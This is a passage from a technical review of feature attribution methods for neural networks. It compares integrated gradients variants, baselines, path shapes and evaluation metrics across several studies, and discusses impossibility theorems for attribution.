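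The spread of the scores fits this explanation. The standard deviation for ResNet-18 is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.24 for rank correlations that average 0.97. A spread this large is only possible if most paths score close to 1 and a small share score strongly negative, as we would expect if the output either rises or falls along almost all of each short path.

A comparison with another method that starts from an adversarial image would be more informative. Choi and colleagues include one such method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), in their faithfulness and insertion tests, but not in their test of rising output.

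#### Does rising output predict better attributions?

The results for the other methods in the table give little reason to think so. Between IG and Guided IG, the method whose output rose more consistently had the lower insertion score on four of the six networks, although the insertion scores differed by only 0.01 on two of those four. On ViT-B/16, Blur IG had a rising-output score of just 0.27 but an insertion score of 0.59, nearly twice that of IG.

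These comparisons show that a method can do well on insertion without rising output. They don't show that rising output is useless, because they also change the path and, for Blur IG, the baseline.

The evidence for low curvature is even weaker. Choi and colleagues cite the rising-output scores and plots of confidence along the path to argue that their paths have much lower curvature. But the scores are rank correlations, which ignore the size of each step. An output of $\alpha^{10}$ scores a perfect 1, although its slope grows from 0 to 10 along the path.

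#### Insertion and faithfulness correlation

The insertion results are the strongest evidence for unlearned baselines because they are averaged over 10,000 images and the differences are large. Kim and colleagues also measured insertion on ImageNet with ResNet-18, and their scores match those of Choi and colleagues for IG (0.26 in both papers) and nearly match for Blur IG (0.35 and 0.34). For AGI, however, Kim and colleagues report 0.26, while Choi and colleagues report 0.56. The score of a method with adversarial baselines may therefore depend heavily on the settings of the method or the test.

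On faithfulness correlation, unlearned baselines scored highest on three networks, tied with AGI on two, and scored below Guided IG and AGI on ConvNeXt-T. Scores were low for every method. On ResNet-18, for example, unlearned baselines scored 0.12 and IG scored 0.06.

Choi and colleagues report absolute values, so attributions that point in the wrong direction count as much as those that point in the right one, and chance alone produces a positive score. If the test used 100 random sets of pixels per image, attributions unrelated to the network would average about 0.08. The ranking may still be informative, but a score of 0.06 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of sets.

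#### Resistance to attack

For the robustness test, Choi and colleagues altered each photograph to change its attributions as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. No colour value could change by more than 8/255. They then compared the attributions before and after the alteration.

| Network | Rank correlation: unlearned | IG | Overlap of top 1,000 pixels: unlearned | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
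| ResNet-18 | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.302 | 0.009 | 39.4% | 17.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.292 | 0.010 | 34.8% | 15.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.290 | 0.143 | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| Swin-T | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |

The rows for ResNet-18 and Swin-T are identical. They also match for the three other methods in the original tables, so ten numbers agree to the last digit. ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network and Swin-T is a transformer, so a copying error is much more likely than a coincidence. The tables therefore give usable results for at most five networks, and they don't show which row is wrong.

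On the remaining networks, the unlearned baselines clearly do better than IG, but at a rank correlation of 0.3 the attack has still rearranged most of the heatmap. The advantage may also have little to do with low curvature. The method computes a new baseline for the altered photograph, so an effective attack is harder to find because it has to anticipate how the baseline will move.

#### A small trial on language models

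Activation patching replaces one internal activation of a language model with its value from another input and records how the output changes. This is slow because each activation needs its own run. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate all these changes at once. Choi and colleagues used their method to choose the baseline for this approximation and measured how far its results were from those of activation patching on 100 prompts.

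| Model | Distance with random baseline | Distance with unlearned baseline | Unlearned as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 6.64 | 3.12 | 47% |
| GPT2-medium | 35.00 | 15.26 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.17 | 5.25 | 52% |

The error was about half as large on all three models, without any tuning for text. However, a gradient approximation is more accurate over short distances, whatever the baseline's direction. Converting the unlearned baseline back into words returned the original prompt, which confirms that it was very close. Choi and colleagues give no distance for the random baselines, so the improvement may come from closeness alone. The distances in the table are also absolute, so they shrink when the effects are small.

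### Four controlled comparisons

New methods often change the baseline and the path together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger (November 2026) changed one at a time in most of their comparisons. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds, and 1,020 photographs of flowers from 102 classes. Their classifiers were the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2.

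The comparison covered fifteen attribution methods and nine measures. Five measures concern faithfulness: deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and two related correlations for ranked groups of pixels. Three concern location, and the last is class similarity. Removed pixels were filled with the dataset's average colour.

Some of the methods follow the path of a generative model from noise to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger used two such models, a flow model whose paths are nearly straight and a diffusion model whose paths bend more. They compared the following configurations:

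1. Path shape: the learned path against a straight line from the same baseline.
2. Pairing: each photograph's own noise baseline against one that belongs to another photograph, both with straight lines.
3. Random baselines: the learned path against a straight line from one random noise image, with no generative model.
4. Averaging: straight lines from 16 random baselines against 16 random paths from one random baseline.

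For each dataset, classifier and measure, they tested whether the difference between the two sides was statistically significant. The location measures need object outlines, which the flower photographs lack, and this leaves 48 tests per row.

| Comparison | Generative model | First better | No difference detected | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line vs. learned path | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
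| Straight line vs. learned path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled vs. own baselines | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled vs. own baselines | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One random baseline vs. learned path | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| One random baseline vs. learned path | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 random baselines vs. 16 random paths | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The next table gives average scores over the three datasets and two classifiers. The first three generative rows use the flow model.

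| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.612 |
| Learned path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| Straight line, same baseline | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.546 |
| Straight line, shuffled baseline | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.068 | 0.529 |
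| One random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 16 random paths, one random baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

#### Path shape

Straightening the diffusion model's paths improved deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation in every setting. The flow model's paths are already almost straight, and straightening them improved results about as often as it worsened them. The learned paths scored best in all six tests on one of the ranked-group correlations, while the straight lines scored best in all six on class similarity.

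Kavak and Wachinger conclude that learned curves are unnecessary. This is fair for these two models, since a curve that requires a large generative network should give a consistent gain. But they also note that failing to detect a difference does not show that two methods are equivalent.

The earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues on small photographs fits this. On deletion with a blurred fill, the straight line from the new baseline scored 0.301 and the learned path from the same baseline scored 0.313. Ordinary IG with its original baseline scored 0.387, so most of the improvement came from the new baseline.

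#### Pairing

Shuffling the baselines lowered the deletion score in all twelve combinations of dataset, classifier and generative model. This counts against the idea that each photograph needs its own matching noise image, the kind optimal transport would provide.

This result is also weak evidence against proximity. Shuffling improved the deletion scores, even though it moves the baselines further from their photographs if the learned pairing resembles the optimal one, which minimizes the average squared distance between them.

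#### Random baselines

Replacing the generative model with one random noise image changes both the baseline and the path, so the third comparison alone doesn't show which change mattered. The random baseline's average score is about as good as that of a shuffled baseline from the flow model, so the flow model seems to have served mainly as a compute-intensive source of noise.

#### Averaging

The best method overall, Expected Gaussian IG, averages IG over 16 random baselines:

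$$A_i(x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x'^{(m)}\big).$$

The baselines are the clipped noise images described earlier, on a scale from $-1$ (black) to 1 (white). The attributions sum to the output at the photograph minus the average output at the 16 baselines. The method ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Compared with IG from a black baseline, it reduced deletion from 0.264 to 0.090 and raised insertion from 0.277 to 0.458. Both scores improved on every dataset with both classifiers, but the method needs 16 times as many gradient evaluations.

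A linear model shows why averaging over baselines helps. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, one random baseline $z$ gives it the attribution $w_i(x_i - z_i)$. The standard deviation of $z_i$ is 0.72, which is large compared with the range of possible pixel values. Averaging over 16 baselines reduces the standard deviation of the mean baseline value to 0.18. Averaging over 16 paths from the same baseline leaves it at 0.72, because every path gives the same attributions on a linear model. This matches the faithfulness correlations, which hardly change with more paths but nearly triple with more baselines.

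Kavak and Wachinger's numbers support a weaker claim than their summary of this comparison, "path design is overrated". With one random baseline in both cases, going from one straight line to 16 random paths accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement in deletion and nearly two thirds in insertion.

Some of the gain remains without the extra computation. With nine random paths and about as many gradient evaluations as a single straight line uses, deletion improves from 0.127 to 0.114 and insertion from 0.347 to 0.398, but faithfulness correlation and class similarity get worse.

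### Did the fill colour favour the random baselines?

Kavak and Wachinger chose the average colour as the fill partly so that it would not coincide with IG's black baseline. But it is close to the centre of their random baselines. For ImageNet, the fill's three colour channels are between $-0.19$ and $-0.03$, and the random baselines average 0.

On a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with a fill of 0 lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Averaging IG over many random baselines gives the same number, whereas a black baseline gives $w_i(x_i + 1)$. Random baselines therefore do well on this test partly because their average matches the fill.

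The results for gradient times input suggest that this matters in practice. The pixel scale is centred on mid-grey, so this method also multiplies the gradient by each pixel's distance from mid-grey. It beat black-baseline IG on all five faithfulness measures, although saturation affects it more. IG was slightly ahead on the four measures that remove no pixels.

Expected Gaussian IG, by contrast, also leads on measures without a fill. Its top pixel fell on the object 85% of the time, compared with 71% for black-baseline IG, and its class similarity was lower, at 0.400 against 0.612. The fill may exaggerate its advantage but can't account for all of it. Testing a single average-colour baseline would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from randomness and how much from avoiding black.

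### What the random baselines imply for proximity

Random noise images are very far from the photographs they help to explain. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a mid-grey image is at a distance of about 139 from a typical random baseline, 194 from a black one and 0.25 from an unlearned one. A method can therefore do well on all these measures with baselines hundreds of times further away than Choi and colleagues allow, which counts against requiring baselines to be close to the image.

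The two papers do not show that distant baselines are better than close ones. Neither paper varied the baseline's distance while keeping everything else the same. Kavak and Wachinger did not test unlearned baselines, and scores from the two papers are not comparable because the networks, fills and step sizes differ.

### Path shape from a black baseline

The largest reported benefit of changing only the path comes from Kim and colleagues' Spectral IG, which adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. They started both Spectral IG and ordinary IG from a black image. The table shows insertion minus deletion, where higher is better.

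| Dataset | Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| ImageNet | Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |
| Pets | IG | 0.379 | 0.526 | 0.344 |
| Pets | Spectral IG | 0.521 | 0.653 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | IG | 0.177 | 0.318 | 0.255 |
| Flowers | Spectral IG | 0.253 | 0.322 | 0.282 |

Spectral IG performs best in all nine cases, although the margin is very small for VGG-16 on flowers. It also had the best ROAR result on CIFAR-10, where removing half the pixels and retraining reduced accuracy to about 30%. It takes only about 16% longer than IG. In a pilot study on text, however, it came close to IG only with settings that make the two paths similar.

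These findings are compatible with the weak results for learned curves. With a black baseline, a straight-line path gives black pixels no credit, but the spectral path can brighten these pixels and darken them again, so they can receive credit. Few pixels match a noise baseline, so a curved path has less of this problem to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because random paths also improved deletion and insertion from a noise baseline.

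Steering a path towards a high score seems to matter less. DiffIG, another recent method, samples several paths from a diffusion model and guides them with a predictor of insertion minus deletion, which is also the score used to evaluate it. According to Kavak and Wachinger, DiffIG's published results show that it keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without this guidance, and that averaging more paths improves the score substantially.

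### Which properties have been isolated

| Property or choice | Isolated? | Evidence on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Path shape | Yes | No consistent gain from learned curves, but gains from spectral and random paths |
| Pairing photographs with their own baselines | Yes | Shuffled baselines did better on deletion in all twelve settings |
| Averaging over baselines | Yes | Better than averaging over paths in 40 of 48 tests |
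| Rising output | No | Bundled with closeness and an adversarial direction |
| Proximity | No | Bundled with rising output, while distant random baselines also do well |
| Low curvature | No | No direct measurement for unlearned baselines |
| Closeness to the training data | No | Bundled with other differences between methods |

Comparing Guided IG with IG comes closest to testing low curvature separately, since both can use a black baseline while only Guided IG avoids steep regions. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, Guided IG did better than IG on deletion and worse on insertion. However, avoiding steep regions is not the same as avoiding curved ones, since a linear model can be steep but has no curvature.

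Expected Gradients, which uses real photographs as baselines, is the nearest test of whether closeness to the training data helps. It scored 0.174 on deletion and 0.372 on insertion, worse than using 16 random noise images as baselines. However, the study's version evaluates the gradient at randomly sampled points instead of integrating along each path, so the two methods differ in more than their baselines.

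Two changes to the experiment by Choi and colleagues would separate the effect of closeness from that of rising output. The first places baselines at the same distance of 0.25 but in random directions, which removes the search for lower confidence. The second keeps the direction that the search finds but moves the baseline 10 or 100 times further away, and checks whether the output still rises. Closeness would be enough to explain the results if the random directions gave equally good insertion scores, and unnecessary if the distant baselines did.

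## What carries over from a simple model to a deep network

Much of the case for rising output, low curvature and proximity comes from theorems and small models, because no experiment on trained networks has isolated any of them. How far this evidence applies to a deep network depends on the kind of inference we draw from it.

| Evidence | What follows for a deep network |
|---|---|
| A theorem about all differentiable models | It holds for every network that meets its conditions |
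| A counterexample on a small model | A claim about all models is false |
| Agreement with a known answer | The code computes its formula correctly, at least on models of that kind |
| A method's success on a small model | Little, unless the model shares the feature of the network that matters |

Completeness is a theorem of this kind. It holds for networks of any size with smooth activation functions, but not for the mixture-of-experts model whose output is discontinuous.

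Conditions are easy to overlook, though. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom returns the gradient times $x - x'$, plus a remainder of at most $cnL/2$. Here $n$ is the number of features and $L$ bounds the Hessian. The constant $c$ limits how far the attributions can move when the model's outputs change slightly. They present the theorem as a generalization of earlier findings about IG and similar methods, but IG has no such constant. Take

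$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

whose output is always within 0.01 of $x_1$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the sine term is zero, but its partial derivatives are 10 and $-10$. IG therefore returns $(11, -10)$, compared with $(1, 0)$ for the model $x_1$. The theorem does cover Shapley-Shubik, which uses only outputs at the corners and returns about $(1.008, -0.008)$.

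Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then gradually reducing the smoothing. But $L$ grows without limit as the smoothing decreases, so the bound eventually rules nothing out.

A counterexample doesn't have to resemble a real network. The model $x_1 + (x_2 - 0.5)^2$ disproved the claim that rising output guarantees the sign condition, but we can't infer from it how often the claim fails in practice. If a claim concerns only ReLU networks, the counterexample must be a function that such a network can compute, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

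Zhang and colleagues checked computed attributions against exact ones. They used the function $\sum_i \sin x_i$, whose exact attributions along the straight line from zero are $\sin x_i$, and drew 50,000 inputs with ten features, each uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. With 10 to 200 steps, the error scaled as the step count to the power $-0.9967$ when they sampled the start of each step, and $-2.0004$ when they sampled the middle. The theoretical powers are $-1$ and $-2$.

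This is strong evidence that the code is right for additive models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't test their transport paths, because an additive model has the same attributions on every path. It would also miss some bugs. For example, code that kept all other features at the baseline while differentiating with respect to one of them would pass, but for $x_1x_2$ it would return $(0,0)$ instead of $(1/2, 1/2)$.

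Success on a small model is the weakest evidence that a method will work on a deep network. Zhang and colleagues trained flows between two ten-dimensional Gaussians, for which the optimal flow has a formula. The first round of training gave a kinetic action 22% above the minimum, and the second cut the excess to 0.2%. For their image flows, the second round lowered the action by only about 5%, and nobody knows the minimum. A network can easily learn the optimal map between two Gaussians because it is linear, unlike the map from noise to photographs.

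A small model supports a conclusion about deep networks when the same mechanism operates in both. For example, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ makes IG with a black baseline give black pixels zero attribution, both in the two-pixel model $x_1(1 - x_2)$ and in a network applied to photographs.

### What Gaussian models leave out

Gaussian mixtures lack at least four features of deep networks that affect attribution.

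The output of a Gaussian classifier has no kinks. If the classes have equal covariances, a class probability changes direction at most once along any line, whereas the output of a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of $n$ units can change direction $n$ times. The gradient at the network's input therefore doesn't determine whether the output keeps rising along the whole line.

The examples also have very few input dimensions. Completeness is one equation, so it leaves one attribution undetermined with two features, but 150,527 with the 150,528 values of a colour photograph. The number of dimensions also affects how much the choice of baseline matters. With two features, moving the baseline a short distance from the input in a random direction changes the output by 64% as much, on average, as moving it the same distance along the gradient. With 150,528 features, the figure is only 0.2%,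 so a two-feature test misses most of the difference between an adversarial baseline and a random one.

Small perturbations rarely overturn a Gaussian model's prediction. If two classes lie six standard deviations apart, an input must move 0.77 standard deviations to lower the confidence from 99% to 50%, which is as large as ordinary variation within a class. On image networks, Choi and colleagues found that an invisible change was enough. The number of dimensions explains part of this difference. If a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every feature by 1/255 in the worst direction lowers the output by 5.9 with 150,528 features, but by less than 0.0001 with two. A nearby baseline can therefore be adversarial on a network even when one is harmless on a Gaussian model.

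The formula for a Gaussian mixture fixes its output even where there are no data, whereas training leaves a network's output there largely undetermined. The two models that agree on the unit circle showed that IG can depend on this output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for interventional Shapley values. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid on a square and have an average output of zero, these values give information about the model's other predictions if the data fill the square, but none if the data lie only on its diagonal, because the model can then take any suitable values off the diagonal.

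### The impossibility theorems

Attributions can be unreliable for a rich class of models even without empty regions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat an attribution as evidence for answering a question about the model, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. They judge a decision rule by its probability of being right on the least favourable model whose output rises, and its probability of being right on the least favourable model whose output falls. Guessing makes these two probabilities sum to 1. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can achieve a higher sum. The result covers IG and SHAP, and neural networks easily meet the richness condition.

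Two functions of one feature show why:

$$u(x_1) = x_1, \qquad v(x_1) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,x_1 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0.8,\\ 2 - x_1 & \text{if } x_1 > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

Two different functions of $x_1$ can both be 0 at the baseline $x_1' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x_1 = 1$. Adding the same function of the other features to each gives two models that are additive in $x_1$ and the rest. Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom then give $x_1$ an attribution of 1 in both models, and integrated gradients also gives the other features the same attributions in both. But raising $x_1$ to 1.1 can increase the output of the first model by 0.1 and lower that of the second by 0.1.

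Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell the two models apart. If they answer "rises" with probability $q$, they are right about the first model with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1 - q$, so the two probabilities sum to 1. For methods that average over many baselines, $v$ must also have the same average as $u$ over those baselines, which can be achieved by adding another bend.

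The construction requires a class containing models that behave differently near the input and compensate for the difference elsewhere. It also requires a baseline outside that neighbourhood, since otherwise there would be no room to compensate. A class of linear models does not meet the first requirement, and IG gives the right answer for such a class.

The same reasoning applies to testing whether a model uses a feature at all. In the earlier one-feature bump example, IG gave the feature zero attribution, as it does for a feature the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to spurious features and to algorithmic recourse (advising people how to change an unfavourable decision).

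The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At the input, it is 1 for $u$ and $-1$ for $v$, which gives the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues give other cases in which the gradient succeeds and IG fails. But the gradient also fails if the bend is just past the input, for example at 1.02.

IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

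*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of features can't always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one of two equally good models uses only the first while the other uses only the second. Rankings faithful to each model must put the features in opposite orders. A stable ranking can't change between equally good models, so it must be unfaithful to one of them or leave the pair unranked. This result concerns the choice between models, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a single fixed model.

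### How much curvature matters

An obvious reply is that trained networks are not the worst models in their class. Günther and colleagues make this precise by considering all the models that fit what the user already knows and agree on the prediction being explained. Under their definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows down the predictions these models could make on a finite random sample of other inputs.

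By this definition, the gradient carries no information about continuously differentiable models, even if we know a limit on their slope. Given any sample, we can alter a model only in a region around the input too small to contain a sample point, and give it any permitted gradient at the input. Even a model that stays very close to a linear function can have an arbitrary gradient. The gradient becomes informative if we also know a limit on how fast it changes, because altering it then affects the output over a whole neighbourhood.

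The argument extends to IG because a random sample almost surely misses the straight line from baseline to input. Without a limit on curvature, we can therefore alter the model in a thin tube around the line, which changes IG but not the model's outputs on the sample. Explaining more inputs doesn't solve the problem, since Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and Shapley values that are uninformative for one input remain so for any finite number of inputs.

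With a limit on curvature, we can say when IG gets the local direction right. By the bound from the section on proximity, with $d = x - x'$ and $L$ limiting the Hessian's norm along the path, the average partial derivative $\mathrm{IG}_i/d_i$ must have the same sign as the derivative at the input if

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{d_i}\right| > \frac{L\,\lVert d\rVert}{2}.$$

In the three-class Gaussian example with input $(2,1)$, $L$ is at most 1.2 along the path. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the average derivative for $x_1$ is 1.14, which is below the threshold of 1.34, so its sign is not guaranteed. From $(1, 0.5)$, the average derivative is 0.76 and the threshold is 0.67, so the sign is guaranteed. This is a better argument for a nearby baseline and low curvature than most in the literature, but it requires knowing $L$, which is rarely possible for a deep network.

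Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to the problems with axioms by keeping only linearity. They choose attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build every other model from these functions. With one natural choice, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary uniformly. This doesn't settle the question about $u$ and $v$, because they are equal at the input, so $x_1$ gets the same score in both models.

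Günther and colleagues consider attributions reasonable for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For loan or medical decisions, they want an explanation to come with information about the model's complexity, and even then, being informative is only a minimum requirement.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. Computing the output at 1 and at 1.1 is enough to tell $u$ from $v$.

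This can help even on a smooth model. The table shows how the log-probability of class 2 changes in the three-class example when we move one feature of the input $(2,1)$ by 0.5.

| Feature | Increase by 0.5 | Decrease by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $+0.145$ | $-0.312$ |
| $x_2$ | $-0.168$ | $+0.070$ |

For an increase, $x_2$ matters slightly more than $x_1$, but for a decrease, $x_1$ matters more than four times as much as $x_2$. The gradient and IG from either baseline rank $x_1$ first, which is right only for decreases, and no single number per feature could represent both rankings.

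*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, IG and gradient times input with the measured effects of directly changing features inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's internal activity into many separate features. Methods that agreed with one another did not reliably agree with the measured effects, and most of the associations with those effects disappeared after statistical correction. The attributions detected inserted sentiment well above chance but could not locate deletions.

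Direct tests require a precise question. For example, practitioners often discard features whose average absolute SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) first defines this as safe if the feature does not influence the output on inputs that the data can contain.

The number of model evaluations needed depends on the question. Testing one specific change takes two. If at least 5% of the changes in some neighbourhood lower the output, 59 random trials will find one with 95% probability, but they are very unlikely to find a rare adversarial change. Testing each value of a colour photograph separately takes 150,528 evaluations, whereas IG takes a few hundred gradients. A sensible compromise is to use attributions to choose a few features and then test those directly.

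### What an informative toy test would report

The limits of earlier tests suggest that a better test should use a model with at least two interacting features, because otherwise the path has no effect on the attributions. The test should cover several inputs and baselines and compare the results with exact values. It should also yield a prediction that researchers then check on a trained network.

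| Test | Interacting features | Inputs and baselines | Exact values | Checked on a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Gaussian curve | No | One input, two baselines | No | Yes, for rising output |
| Two clusters | Yes | 20 inputs, 600 baselines | No | No |
| Sum of sines | No | 50,000 inputs, one baseline | Yes | Yes, for the effect of more steps |

The choice of test inputs matters as much as their number. Murphy and Shrestha computed attributions across a whole plane, including for functions that depend only on the distance from the centre. For these functions, with the baseline at the centre and the input at angle $\theta$, IG splits the change in output between the two features in the proportions $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$. SHAP's split varies with the angle in a more complicated way. At 45 degrees, symmetry gives each feature half under both methods, so a test at $(1,1)$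 alone would show no difference between them.

The model with the small sine term can serve as an example of a fuller test. Its two features interact, and it shares with image networks a gradient much larger than the overall change in output would suggest. The exact IG attributions for the input $(1,1)$ are:

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 11 | $-10$ |
| $(0, 0.01)$ | 0.46 | 0.54 |
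| $(0, 0.1)$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average over the unit square | 0.52 | $-0.02$ |

Without the sine term, the average would be 0.50 and 0. The model therefore predicts that averaging over baselines removes most of the distortion, which fits the gains that Kavak and Wachinger measured on image classifiers. But a linear model also predicts gains from averaging, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

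The two explanations imply different effects from a small shift in the baseline. On a linear model, shifting one pixel of the baseline by 0.01 changes that pixel's attribution by only 0.01 times its weight. In the table, a shift of that size changes the attribution of $x_1$ from 11 to 0.46, although the output at the baseline changes by less than 0.01. Researchers could make equally small shifts to a black baseline on a trained network and see which pattern the attributions follow.
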